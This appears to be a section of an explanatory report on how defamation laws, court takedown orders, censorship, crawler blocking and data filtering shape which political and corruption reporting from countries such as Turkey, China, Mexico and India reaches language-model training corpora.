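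The share of items containing a defamatory allegation also varied by language. In Malaysia, it was 22.5% in the English-language newspaper and 12.0% in the Malay one. In Singapore, the figures were 24.4% and 12.5%. The sample was only four newspapers, and one researcher did all the coding, but the gap appeared in both countries. It suggests that a model's training data could contain less criticism in one of a country's languages than in another, even where the same national law applies to both.

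### Mexico's states

Comparing states within one country removes many of the differences between nations. In *Regulation of Speech and Media Coverage of Corruption*, Stanig (2015) compared Mexican states, each of which had its own defamation law. He coded local newspapers for how much attention they gave to wrongdoing by public officials, and found significantly less coverage of corruption in states with more repressive laws. Salazar Rebolledo, who reviews the study, reports up to one fewer critical article a day in the states with the longest prison terms.

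Harsh defamation laws could correlate with less critical reporting even if they don't deter journalists. Politicians with something to hide might keep harsh laws and also buy off newspapers, in which case the payments could explain the weaker coverage. An aggressive press might also provoke politicians into toughening the law, which would make coverage in states with harsh laws look more critical than it otherwise would and hide some of the law's effect.

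Stanig therefore also used instrumental variables. This technique needs a factor, called an instrument, that influences how harsh a state's law is but affects corruption coverage in no other way. The analyst then uses only the differences in harshness that the instrument predicts, which should be unrelated to anything else that shapes coverage. Stanig's results supported the view that the laws caused the reduction in coverage. Like any such estimate, this one assumes that the instrument affects coverage only through the law, which data alone cannot prove.

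Government money is a rival explanation for reduced reporting on the powerful, and researchers have measured it directly in Argentina. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (2011) compares the front pages of the country's four main newspapers with government advertising between 1998 and 2007. When monthly advertising rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, coverage of the government's corruption scandals fell by 0.23 of a front page a month. Governments that can reward newspapers with advertising have less need to sue them.

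Salazar Rebolledo's main criticism of Stanig's study is that it measured the penalties set by law but not whether anyone enforced them. She counted convictions, using official statistics on offences against reputation, a category that covers defamation, insult and publishing true facts that should have stayed private. She compared these counts with headlines from 1,217 issues of leading newspapers in 31 states between 2011 and 2013. About 14% of the headlines were critical of the state's government or policies, or reported a problem in the state.

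Harsher laws did not always mean less critical reporting. Nuevo León threatened up to ten years in prison for the combined offences, yet its newspapers were among the most critical in the country. Nayarit averaged about 20 convictions a year, and none of the sampled headlines there were critical. Conviction counts are hard to interpret, though, because, as Stanig points out, a state may have no convictions either because its press is free or because its journalists are too afraid to break the law.

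Salazar Rebolledo then divided the states that still had these offences into those with both a fairly independent judiciary and a legislature that the governor's party did not control, and those lacking at least one of these protections. In the second group, each extra conviction was associated with about 11% lower odds of a critical headline. In her model, after ten convictions, a headline has a 7% chance of being critical in those states and a 15% chance in states with both protections.

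She found no significant effect in the protected states, which fits her theory that judges and opposition legislators can shield the press. But the estimate for those states is very imprecise. It is compatible with a fall as large as the one in the unprotected states, so the two groups may not differ. The conviction figures also include disputes between private citizens, because the statistics do not identify journalists.

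### Fifteen new laws and four regulators

In *Press Freedom and Reporting on Corruption*, Swami, Romero and Wibbels (2024) examined what happens to corruption coverage when the rules change. Their project, Machine Learning for Peace, used a language model to classify more than 110 million news articles from 2012 to 2024 and measured how often the domestic press in 62 developing countries covered corruption. They found 46 unusually large annual drops in countries' scores on the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index. They could trace 15 of these to a legal change and four to a change in how the government regulated the media.

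Swami and colleagues then compared coverage in the 18 months before and after each change. They found no clear pattern after the 15 legal changes, but coverage of government corruption fell consistently after the four regulatory changes, which were in Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Hungary and Moldova. In Cameroon and Hungary, the government had appointed a new head of the media regulator. They suggest that a regulator can act quickly when a scandal breaks, whereas a law has to go through parliament.

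Four cases are very few, and governments made these changes when corruption was taking up a growing share of the news. Swami and colleagues see this timing as a sign that governments were trying to stop the coverage. But scandals usually fade from the news on their own, so coverage would probably have fallen somewhat from a peak even if the regulator had stayed the same. Comparing a country before and after the change cannot separate this decline from the effect of the change itself. A better test would compare it with countries where coverage had reached a similar peak but the regulator had not changed.

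The result for the 15 laws need not conflict with Stanig's, because the two studies measure different things. Stanig compared places with different laws, where newspapers had time to adapt. Editors become more cautious after each prosecution, and young reporters learn from them. If a new law eventually cut corruption coverage by 20%, spread evenly over ten years, coverage would be down only 3% after 18 months, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

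Newspapers may also change their behaviour before a law takes effect. Swami and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for their result, since a bill can spend a long time in parliament, but it can only be part of the explanation. If editors had become cautious six months early, the decline should still appear in the 18 months of data before the law. It would disappear only if they had started even earlier, or if the timing varied so much between countries that averaging hid it.

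The laws also differed, because Swami and colleagues studied broad legal restrictions on the press, such as Tanzania's Cybercrimes Act of 2015, rather than defamation laws specifically. A government might aim such a law at bloggers or opposition activists and leave established newspapers alone. Swami and colleagues also sampled high-quality national and local outlets, which may be better able to afford lawyers than the local papers Stanig studied. Salazar Rebolledo cites American research from 1990 that found most libel suits were against small newspapers, which could rarely pay for a vigorous defence.

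Counting articles about corruption may also miss a change in their content. A newspaper that stops investigating the president's family and starts reporting the arrests of the president's rivals for bribery could publish as many corruption stories as before. Stanig's measure of attention to official wrongdoing could have a similar weakness, but if it hid part of a chilling effect, the true effect would be larger than the one he found.

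The slow effects probably matter more for language models, because a corpus contains text from many years, most of it written long after the laws came into force. Stanig's comparison is therefore more relevant here than a comparison of the months around a new law. However, it covers only one country's local press, so its numbers are not a reliable guide to Thailand or Turkey. Swami and colleagues also found that a significant amount of corruption reporting continues even under severe restrictions, so a model may still have some reporting to learn from in a country with harsh laws.

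### How much of what disappears is true?

Defenders of strong libel laws argue that the missing stories are no great loss. Renas and colleagues quote one commentator who thought libel law chills only the "feverish pursuit of sensation". The content studies can't directly refute this, because none of them checked whether the allegations they counted were true, and nobody can check allegations that were never published.

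Defamation laws may deter accurate reporting as well as rumour. A well-run court should deter a reporter with documents and named sources less than one with only a rumour. But both have to pay for a defence, which is hardest for local papers with little money. A careful local paper may therefore drop a true story that a rich, careless national paper would print. Accuracy gives even less protection where the law punishes insults or true statements.

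Defamation law can also protect people who expose wrongdoing. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Anti-Defamation Laws* cites Gustavo Gorriti, a Peruvian journalist whose publication helped uncover millions of dollars in bribes to public officials. Some media outlets then falsely linked him to directors of the construction company he had investigated. If such stories remain online unchallenged, a model may learn to associate an investigator with the corruption he uncovered. A libel suit is one of the few ways he can get them corrected, but a corrupt official could use the same kind of law against him.

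## What do censorship and takedown orders remove?

The material removed varies by country. In 2011, censors in China deleted posts about protests much more often than posts that merely criticised officials. Turkish courts have ordered websites to delete, or internet providers to block, tens of thousands of news articles, many about corruption. Neither fact shows how much text is missing from a language model's training data, because an article blocked in Turkey may still be readable in other countries.

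### How a page disappears

| Method | Who carries it out | What a crawler in another country finds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion at source | The publisher or platform | Nothing at the old address |
| Geo-blocking | Internet providers or the platform | The full page |
| Delisting | Search engines | The full page, though fewer links may lead to it |
| Anonymising an archive | The publisher | The story without the person's name |
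| Closing the publisher | Police, courts or the owner | Often nothing from the entire site |

Until 2024, under one Turkish law, online content could be blocked, deleted or delisted to protect "personality rights", which include reputation. Internet providers blocked content, publishers deleted it and search engines delisted it, according to *Article 9 of Law No. 5651*, a history of the law by Turkey's Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD).

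In late 2020, a Turkish court ordered the left-wing daily *Evrensel* to remove a report alleging that a presidential adviser had forged a high school diploma. *Evrensel* complied, and the report was gone when the Committee to Protect Journalists checked the site.

Geo-blocking removes less from a training corpus than deletion does. Police detained the mayor of Istanbul, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in March 2025, and courts then ordered blocks on 985 accounts on the social network X. According to İFÖD's *Conclusion and General Assessment*, X quickly hid many of them from users in Turkey. A crawler outside Turkey could still read those accounts if X allowed it access.

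Search engines sometimes refuse to delist pages. In one case that CPJ (2021) found in Google's records, the company kept 50 URLs in its results despite a Turkish court order. The pages accused a political figure's adviser of getting an undeserved appointment.

Whether a crawler copies a page before it is deleted depends largely on how quickly the deletion happens. A crawler that visits a site once a month has about a one in thirty chance of catching a page that stays up for a day. The same crawler would have dozens of chances to copy an article that a court removed after five years. Expression Interrupted, which covers press freedom in Turkey, quotes a journalist who said that a story about a former minister disappeared within six hours.

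### What Chinese censors deleted

To study deleted posts, researchers have to copy them before censors remove them. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, did this with automated software, which worked faster than the Chinese censors, who mostly read posts by hand. They downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 and repeatedly checked whether each post was still there. Censors often left a notice where a post had been, so the researchers could tell a deletion from a server failure.

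Researchers chose 85 topics, from dissidents to a popular video game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts. Censors had deleted about 13% of posts on average. When the researchers later followed posts on three news events almost in real time, the vast majority of deletions came within 24 hours.

The researchers expected political sensitivity to predict deletion, but it did so only weakly. Censors removed 24% of posts on the topics rated most sensitive and 16% to 17% on the rest. Posting on most topics came in surges, however, so the researchers identified the event behind each of 87 surges and calculated

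M = share of posts deleted during the surge − share deleted at other times

During surges of posts about events that could lead to collective action, such as protests, the share of posts censored was on average 27 percentage points higher than outside the surges. It was 1 point lower during surges about government policies and 4 points lower during surges about other news. During the protest-related surges, censors deleted about 80% of posts, whether they attacked the government or supported it.

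Some of the deleted posts had nothing to do with the state. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a false rumour that its iodine protected against radiation. Censors removed posts about the rumour. They also deleted posts praising Chen Fei, an environmental activist whom the central government supported, from a local website. King and colleagues think the likely reason was his record of organising people.

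Censors deleted reports of people gathering at a higher rate than other posts, but deleted complaints about officials at roughly the ordinary rate, so the surviving posts were a biased sample. A model trained on them would get many posts from people angry about food prices, but few accounts of the villagers who gathered at a battery factory in 2011 because their children had lead poisoning. It would learn little about protests, but would not necessarily describe officials favorably.

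However, King and colleagues could not observe self-censorship or posts that websites blocked before publication. They tested for such blocking in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014) by writing their own posts and submitting them at random to 100 Chinese sites. Automatic filters held about 40% of the submissions for review before anyone could see them. Posts about collective action were again much more likely to be censored, while criticism of the government made no clear difference.

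In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) later reanalysed the 2011 data and found that much of the criticism that survived censorship concerned policies on which the government had asked for public comment. The data are therefore weaker evidence than they first seemed that the government tolerates criticism in general.

The law has also become harsher. In September 2013 China's highest court and prosecutors announced that a defamatory falsehood online could bring a prison sentence if 5,000 people viewed it or 500 reposted it. In 2021 China made slandering "heroes and martyrs" a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Such threats probably work mostly by deterring people from posting, which counts of deleted posts don't measure. King and colleagues studied blogs and forums, so their results may not apply to news or to reference works such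 as Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopaedia.

### News about Turkish officials

In Turkey, the deletions and blocks more directly affect reporting about powerful people. İFÖD counted 49,533 news URLs on 1,149 websites that judges sanctioned under the personality-rights law between 2014 and October 2024. The yearly figure rose from 537 in 2014 to 8,658 in 2023. According to İFÖD, the great majority of the decisions concerned serious allegations, such as bribery, jobs for unqualified people, and links between officials and organised crime.

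A separate count for 2024 suggests a more mixed picture. The journalist Ali Safa Korkut found 8,762 blocked news articles, and the Turkish news site bianet gives his breakdown by subject:

| Subject | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption and irregularities | 1,834 | 21% |
| Celebrity news | 1,559 | 18% |
| Other misconduct | 1,458 | 17% |
| Violence against women | 891 | 10% |
| Everything else | 3,020 | 34% |

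bianet describes most of the articles as being about corruption and misconduct, but those two categories add up to only 38%. Celebrities got almost as many stories blocked as people accused of corruption did, and some of them may have had a good case for privacy. Public officials were the subject of 2,705 of the articles, or 31%, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom.

Businesses used the law too. Of the 1,834 corruption stories, 804 accused public officials, 325 companies and 322 businesspeople. The orders affected major newspapers as well as small opposition sites. bianet's *Turkey blocked record number of web addresses in 2024, surpassing 300,000*, which summarises İFÖD's figures, names *Hürriyet*, one of the country's biggest newspapers, as the most affected outlet, with 248 articles.

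All of these counts are rough, because Turkey's internet regulator has not given İFÖD its official statistics. İFÖD's count is about twice Korkut's for 2022 but only about two-thirds of it for 2024. We can be fairly confident that Turkish courts sanction thousands of news articles a year, but much less confident about the trend. İFÖD's total also combines blocked, deleted and delisted articles, so we can't tell from it how many were unavailable to a crawler outside Turkey.

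Turkey had blocked 1.5 million websites and domain names by the end of 2025. That number is much bigger, but it is nearly useless for this purpose. About 70% of the domains the regulator blocked in 2025 were gambling and betting sites, according to İFÖD's *Domain Names, URLs, News Articles and Content Blocked from Access in 2025*. Another government department blocked the websites of the alcohol brands Jack Daniel's and Bacardi.

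Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled the personality-rights provision, effective 10 October 2024. The court had earlier criticised judges for issuing orders on abstract, general grounds and without hearing the other side. Politicians, senior officials and companies close to the government then turned to national security and privacy laws, and to ordinary civil injunctions. In 2025 İFÖD identified 2,118 news items and 145 news websites and domains sanctioned under the national security provision alone.

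News sites mostly complied with the 2025 orders by deleting the articles, including old ones from their archives. Under the previous law, some judges had refused to consider the public interest in an article because it was no longer current. Crawlers are more likely to have copied an old article before it was deleted, but anyone who builds a new corpus from the live web will miss it.

Some deleted or blocked articles began reappearing online after a Constitutional Court ruling in February 2024, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) reported at the time. But İFÖD found that the lower courts never held a retrial in 57% of the 503 applications in which the Constitutional Court had found a violation, so many of those articles have stayed blocked or deleted.

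Saving copies of web pages from inside Turkey has also become harder. İFÖD's *Digital Lockdown* (2026) lists the web archiving service archive.today among the services that the authorities blocked in 2025. Archivists abroad can still save Turkish pages, but they may not know which local story is about to be taken down.

### Requests to platforms and orders about companies

Google reports that it received 4,006 removal requests from India's government and courts in the first half of 2026, 61% more than in the previous six months. Only Russia and South Korea made more. According to Prokerala's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026), the requests covered 65,091 items, and 2,130 of the requests cited defamation.

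Many of the requests failed. Google removed 19,883 items (31%) for breaking Indian law and 1,415 under its own rules. It took no action on 19,402 and said it had too little information to decide on another 17,473. Google generally relies on courts to decide whether a statement is defamatory, but police sent 72% of India's requests. Google has also received forged court orders, including four fake Indian orders to remove blog posts and entire blogs for defamation.

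It is hard to tell from these figures how much criticism of powerful people was removed. Google's defamation category covers any claim of harm to reputation, whether from a shopkeeper or a minister. The company has a separate category for government criticism, but some requests aimed at criticism may be filed elsewhere, since Google says governments cite defamation, privacy and even copyright when they try to remove political speech. Most of India's requests concerned YouTube, so the removed material was mainly video, which reaches a text corpus only if someone transcribes it.

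Similar totals can also hide differences in what countries censor. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (Yadav, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers English-language tweets that Twitter censored in particular countries between 2011 and 2020. The sample contains 39,447 tweets censored in Germany and 37,243 in Turkey. When a language model sorted the tweets, harmful content such as hate speech was the largest category in Germany and France, while political content was the largest in Turkey and India. German and Turkish removals are therefore unlikely to remove the same kind of text from a corpus. Most of these tweets remained available elsewhere, so researchers could study them.

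Large companies can also get court orders. In September 2025 a Delhi court ordered several journalists, without first hearing from them, to take down allegedly defamatory material about Adani Enterprises, the main company of one of India's largest business groups. India's information ministry then sent notices listing 138 YouTube videos and 83 Instagram posts. Within two weeks another judge set the order aside for four of the journalists, ruling that the court should have heard them.

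An order from one country can also remove an article worldwide. In December 2023, Reuters took down an investigation linking the Indian company Appin to hacking for hire, after a Delhi court ordered it to. People connected with Appin deny the allegations, and Reuters stood by its reporting. The article was missing from the Reuters site for readers and web crawlers in every country until October 2024, when the court lifted its order and Reuters restored it.

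### Hong Kong, Wikipedia and the right to be forgotten

*Apple Daily*, Hong Kong's best-known pro-democracy newspaper, closed in June 2021 after police arrested its executives and the authorities froze its assets under the national security law. A court order against a single article removes one allegation, but this closure took down the newspaper's website and 26 years of articles, including sports reports and restaurant reviews that nobody had objected to. Volunteers saved some of them. A court convicted the paper's founder, Jimmy Lai, of national security offences in December 2025 and sentenced him to 20 years in prison in February 2026.

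In 2024, the Indian news agency ANI sued the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, for defamation, seeking 20 million rupees, as Supreme Court Observer's *What the ANI v Wikimedia case tells us about 'open justice'* recounts. The suit was over ANI's Wikipedia article, which said the agency had been criticized as a "propaganda tool" for the government. Wikipedia's volunteers then wrote an article about the lawsuit. The Delhi High Court ordered the foundation to take that article down. The foundation complied, and the article became unavailable worldwide.

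India's Supreme Court reversed both High Court orders. On 17 April 2025 it set aside an order to remove the allegedly defamatory statements about ANI. Newslaundry's *SC sets aside HC takedown order in Wikipedia-ANI case* (2025) reports that it did so because it was unclear who would decide whether the statements were false. On 9 May it quashed the order against the article about the lawsuit. ANI remained free to ask for another temporary order, and the defamation suit went back to a single High Court judge, according to Bar and Bench.

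Removal requests in European courts have mostly come from people with much less power than a newspaper owner or a national news agency. In *Google Spain* (2014), a Spanish man objected that searching his name brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about a forced sale of property to pay his debts. The European Union's highest court ruled that people could ask a search engine to remove outdated or irrelevant results for their name. The newspaper kept its notices online. In 2019 the same court held that EU law does not require Google to remove such results worldwide.

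*Hurbain v. Belgium* went further because the court order changed the article itself. In 1994 the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* named a driver who had caused a fatal crash. He later served his sentence and was legally rehabilitated, but the article was still in the paper's free online archive, and Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace his name with a letter. In a final judgment in July 2023, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by twelve votes to five that the order did not violate freedom of expression. A model trained on the altered archive can still learn about the crash, but not the driver's name.

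That seems a small loss to public knowledge, and possibly a real benefit to the driver. Both courts weighed whether the person is a public figure, which should make it harder for a minister to use these rulings. But the idea has spread to places where judges apply it less carefully. An editor at the Turkish online newspaper *Gazete Duvar* told CPJ in 2021 that the paper was receiving more notices alleging that articles violated someone's "right to be forgotten".

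Google reports these private delisting requests separately from its figures on government requests, according to *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021*.

### When suppression draws attention

Trying to suppress a story can make more people write about it. In Turkey, a businessman who had been at school with President Erdoğan's son Bilal won a public contract worth 280 million lira in 2020. Courts blocked articles about the contract, journalists reported the ban, and courts then blocked those reports. By August 2024 there had been six rounds of this, according to bianet. One of the banned headlines, "Access ban on report about access ban on tender won by Bilal Erdoğan's friend", still told readers roughly what the original story was.

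ANI's lawsuit had a similar effect. The Kathmandu Post's *India Supreme Court reverses content takedown order against Wikipedia operator* (2025), a Reuters report, repeats the phrase "propaganda tool" for readers in Nepal, many of whom had probably never seen ANI's Wikipedia page.

The best evidence that censorship can backfire on a large scale comes from China. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied what happened after China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. Millions of users got virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a connection comes from, to keep using Instagram. The VPNs also let them reach sites China had blocked for years. Many joined Twitter and Facebook, read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and began discussing the protests, despite having shown little interest in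 politics before.

But Hobbs and Roberts studied a sudden block on a service people already used every day. Someone who has never read a particular newspaper won't buy a VPN to reach it, and few people will notice when a court removes a ten-year-old article about a provincial contract. Their main finding also concerns what people could read, and extra readers of an existing Wikipedia page don't add text to a corpus, although new Twitter posts may.

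Famous cases of backfiring are also a biased sample, because we hear about a suppressed story mainly when the suppression fails. Six rounds of orders over one contract became news, while most of the 49,533 sanctioned addresses did not. İFÖD has tried to correct for this by cataloguing the orders, but according to Medya News, a Turkish court blocked its report for 2021 at the request of a yoga instructor.

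### Pages that vanish on their own

Most pages that disappear from the web probably do so for reasons other than censorship. Companies close, newspapers redesign their sites, and people stop paying for their domain names. *When Online Content Disappears* (Pew Research Center, 2024) found that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. A researcher who counted every dead link on a Turkish news site as censorship would greatly overestimate how much the courts had removed.

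Court-ordered deletions could cause most of the bias in the surviving articles even if they cause few of the losses. For example, a hypothetical news site has 100,000 articles, of which 1,000 (1%) accuse officials of wrongdoing. Courts order it to delete 300 of those. Over the following years, a quarter of the remaining articles disappear for ordinary reasons, regardless of subject. That leaves 74,775 articles, of which 525 (0.7%) accuse officials. The courts caused only about 1% of the losses but the entire fall in the share of accusations.

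Ordinary decay probably doesn't affect all publishers equally. A small investigative site that runs out of money may lose its whole archive, while a ministry can pay to keep its press releases online indefinitely. The surviving record may therefore favour powerful institutions even in a country with no censorship. Decay and legal pressure can also overlap, since legal bills may bankrupt a newspaper.

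Someone who finds a dead link often can't tell which of these happened. Web standards include an error code, 451, for pages withheld for legal reasons, but publishers don't have to use it. A deleted article often returns the same "not found" message as a page that somebody forgot to move.

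## What reaches the training data?

Text that follows Chinese government scripts makes up a measurable share of the Chinese-language training data that researchers can inspect, and most of it comes from websites with no known link to the state or the press. Independent reporting seems to be getting harder to collect because reputable news publishers increasingly block the crawlers that gather text for AI. But the evidence on blocking comes mostly from English-language sites, so it is weak evidence about the press in countries with harsh speech laws.

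### Which pages a crawler fetches

Common Crawl copies only part of the web. Each month, according to Waight and colleagues, it downloads a roughly random sample of pages from a much larger database of addresses, without following their links. The database combines addresses from a defunct search engine, known domains and sitemaps, the lists of pages that website owners publish for crawlers. A ministry with a well-maintained sitemap should therefore be easier to find than a dissident's new blog, though this is a guess based on the method.

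*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compared domain lists drawn mainly from Common Crawl's July to September 2026 crawls with the number of registered domains in five European countries. The lists covered from 13% of registered domains in Germany to 31% in Poland. Coverage of working websites is probably higher, since about a fifth of a random sample of Slovak domains did not respond.

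Common Crawl includes content from Chinese state websites. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt searched it for 326 domains, including government sites and state media, and found content from 325. They call such material sanitized, meaning it is what remains after deletion, alteration and self-censorship.

This finding is very limited evidence about influence. One page is enough for a domain to count, so the 325 domains could supply a large share of the Chinese text or almost none of it. Developers then filter the crawl, and the effect of the remaining pages depends on what else is in the training data on the same subject. A search for 326 independent newspapers might also find nearly all of them.

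### Who keeps crawlers out

Publishers usually refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit a site. The file can't block a crawler that ignores it. However, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites research showing that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect machine-readable refusals.

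Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared about 3,300 reputable news sites with about 670 misinformation sites. By May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. They also tracked how many sites barred Common Crawl's own crawler:

| Type of site | September 2023 | May 2025 |
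|---|---|---|
| Reputable news | 4.8% | 48.2% |
| Misinformation | 1.0% | 3.1% |

The gap in actual access may be smaller than these figures suggest, because some websites also block crawlers at the server. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name of Anthropic's crawler, about a quarter of the sites in each group blocked the requests.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured how much of FineWeb, a cleaned English-language dataset made from Common Crawl, came from outlets rated high for factual reporting. The share fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. Crawler bans are a likely cause, since 55.4% of these outlets barred OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of outlets with a low rating. But comparing two releases can't rule out other causes.

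Both studies rely on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that mainly covers English-language sources, and neither sorts outlets by press freedom. A high rating does not mean an outlet is independent, because a state newspaper could avoid plain falsehoods for years without criticising a minister.

Surveys of individual countries suggest that blocking is much less common outside the richest media markets. Eight in ten of the world's biggest news sites block AI training (Press Gazette, *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*). In South Africa, 30.4% of 263 news sites blocked at least one AI crawler (Davis, 2026, *‘Extraction without compensation’*). In Brazil, the figure was 7.2% in November 2025 (Commbox, *The Protocol Gap*).

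Small, independent and vernacular outlets in South Africa are less likely to block crawlers than big publishers. Davis says this is because they have less technical expertise and because publishers that depend on Google for readers fear becoming harder to find. A local newspaper in a country with harsh defamation laws may therefore still be open to crawlers, even if the *New York Times* blocks them.

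Bans on AI crawlers could do more damage to foreign coverage. The BBC, the *New York Times* and the Associated Press all blocked every AI crawler in Press Gazette's analysis. These organisations employ many of the correspondents who can publish what local journalists can't, so blocking may remove from the training data some of the reporting that would otherwise make up for censorship.

Blocking a crawler through robots.txt doesn't delete the copies it has already made. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational quality, more than 20% of the text from before 2024 came from pages that websites had barred Common Crawl from crawling by August 2025. Some publishers also sell access. The *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers and block others. The restrictions therefore mainly limit access to recent reporting,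 and mainly for developers who can't pay for it.

Paywalls also limit what reaches the training data, because a crawler without a subscription often gets only a headline and a few lines. Waight and colleagues suggest that state-owned outlets can afford to stay free to read because they haven't faced the financial pressure that has weakened commercial newspapers.

### Language, quality and duplicates

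After the crawl, software guesses the language of each page, and developers keep the languages they want. FineWeb keeps only English, so it leaves out both a Turkish-language newspaper's investigation of a minister and the minister's press release in Turkish. Its information about Turkey comes from text written in English, including the state broadcaster's English service. Multilingual corpora avoid this problem, but language identification software tends to make more mistakes in languages with little text online. South Africa's vernacular outlets may therefore lose articles at this step even if they let crawlers in.

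Quality filters come next. To make FineWeb-Edu, its builders had a language model rate the educational value of about half a million snippets from 0 to 5. They used those ratings to train a scorer that needed less computing power, ran it on hundreds of millions of snippets, and kept those that got at least 3. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti applied the same test to samples of FineWeb, less than a tenth of the text passed.

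A filter like this favors text that reads like teaching material, whether or not it is true. A ministry's explanation of how a bill becomes law would probably score well, while an angry eyewitness account of a beating by police might not. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also cite research showing that filters for "undesirable" content disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. Neither result compares state text with professional journalism, which may pass these filters just as easily.

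Removing duplicates should reduce state text's share of the training data, since governments often have many outlets print the same thing. But it works best on whole pages. If forty newspapers print an identical script, the software can delete thirty-nine copies, but if each paper puts three paragraphs of the script into a longer local story, all forty may stay. Deduplication can also hide where text came from, because the software may keep a company website's copy of a ministry's statement and delete the original.

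### State text in the Chinese part of CulturaX

Waight and colleagues measured how much state-coordinated text remained after these steps in the Chinese part of CulturaX, which has about 189 million documents. They compared those documents with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping.

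They split every document into overlapping five-word sequences, because people who write independently rarely produce many identical runs of five words. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of documents:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times sequence i appears in the two documents. A pair with no sequences in common scores 0, and a pair of identical documents scores 1. The researchers counted any pair scoring at least 0.2 as a match.

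For example, suppose a script has 100 different five-word sequences and a web page has 400, because the page also carries adverts and other stories. If 40 sequences appear in both, and none appears twice in the same document, the similarity is 40 / (10 × 20) = 0.2. That is just enough for the page to count as a match, although nine-tenths of its sequences are not in the script.

Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs for signs that one text was copied from the other or that both were copied from a shared source. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. So most matches near the cut-off are real, but some are probably false.

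About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. The same method matched only 0.13% of the corpus to a collection of similar size from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Waight and colleagues think this is mainly because standardised official language has spread across the Chinese internet, since most of the matches share only some passages with a script. Their list of domains was incomplete, so the true share from official sources may be higher. Even so, a developer who excluded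 every domain on the list would keep almost nine-tenths of the matching documents.

The 1.64% also leaves out a lot of ordinary government writing. Pages from Chinese government domains and a court website make up 1.65% of the corpus. At most about an eighth of the matches can be on those pages, so the two kinds of official text together make up roughly 3% of the corpus or more.

However, the figures measure how far official wording has spread, which is probably related to, but not the same as, how much official opinion a model is trained on. A document could match because it quotes a long passage from a speech in order to attack it, so a match doesn't show that the document praises anyone.

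### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested the companies' models for traces of it. Language models memorise a small part of their training text and are more likely to memorise passages that recur. The researchers used lasso regression, a statistical method, to find the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated documents from the rest of CulturaX. For comparison, they found a similar number of phrases typical of the other documents.

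The researchers gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the first ten words of each phrase and compared the output with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the real ending was less than 40% of the length of the longer text. If the longer text has 25 characters, that allows up to nine changes.

With refusals excluded, the models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the comparison phrases. The researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise, so the rates don't measure how much of the training data is state media. They cite an estimate that one smaller model could reproduce only about 1% of its training data.

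Official slogans can be so formulaic that a model might predict the ending without having memorised it. The researchers tested this by estimating how predictable the phrases were, and found the state-coordinated ones less predictable than the comparison phrases. The models also reproduced some three-sentence passages picked at random from widely printed scripts, which would be hard to explain as lucky guesses.

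The test is good evidence that state-scripted wording was in the training data, but it can't show which websites supplied it, because a model could have picked up the wording from a textbook or a foreign newspaper that quoted it. The researchers ran the original test in January 2025 and replicated the result on the newest models when they published the study in 2026. In a separate training experiment, they examined how such text affects a model's answers.

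### Rules on what developers may collect

China also regulates training data directly. Its 2023 Interim Measures require companies to use lawful training data, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The same rules ban content that harms the nation's image, and companies need government approval before releasing a model to the public.

China's internet regulator ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. In a public account quoted by Pan and Xu, the regulator said that the developer BaiChuan had "stopped using questionable data sources" and set strict standards for its web crawling. It did not name the sources, which could have been foreign newspapers or, since the campaign also targeted pornography, pornographic sites.

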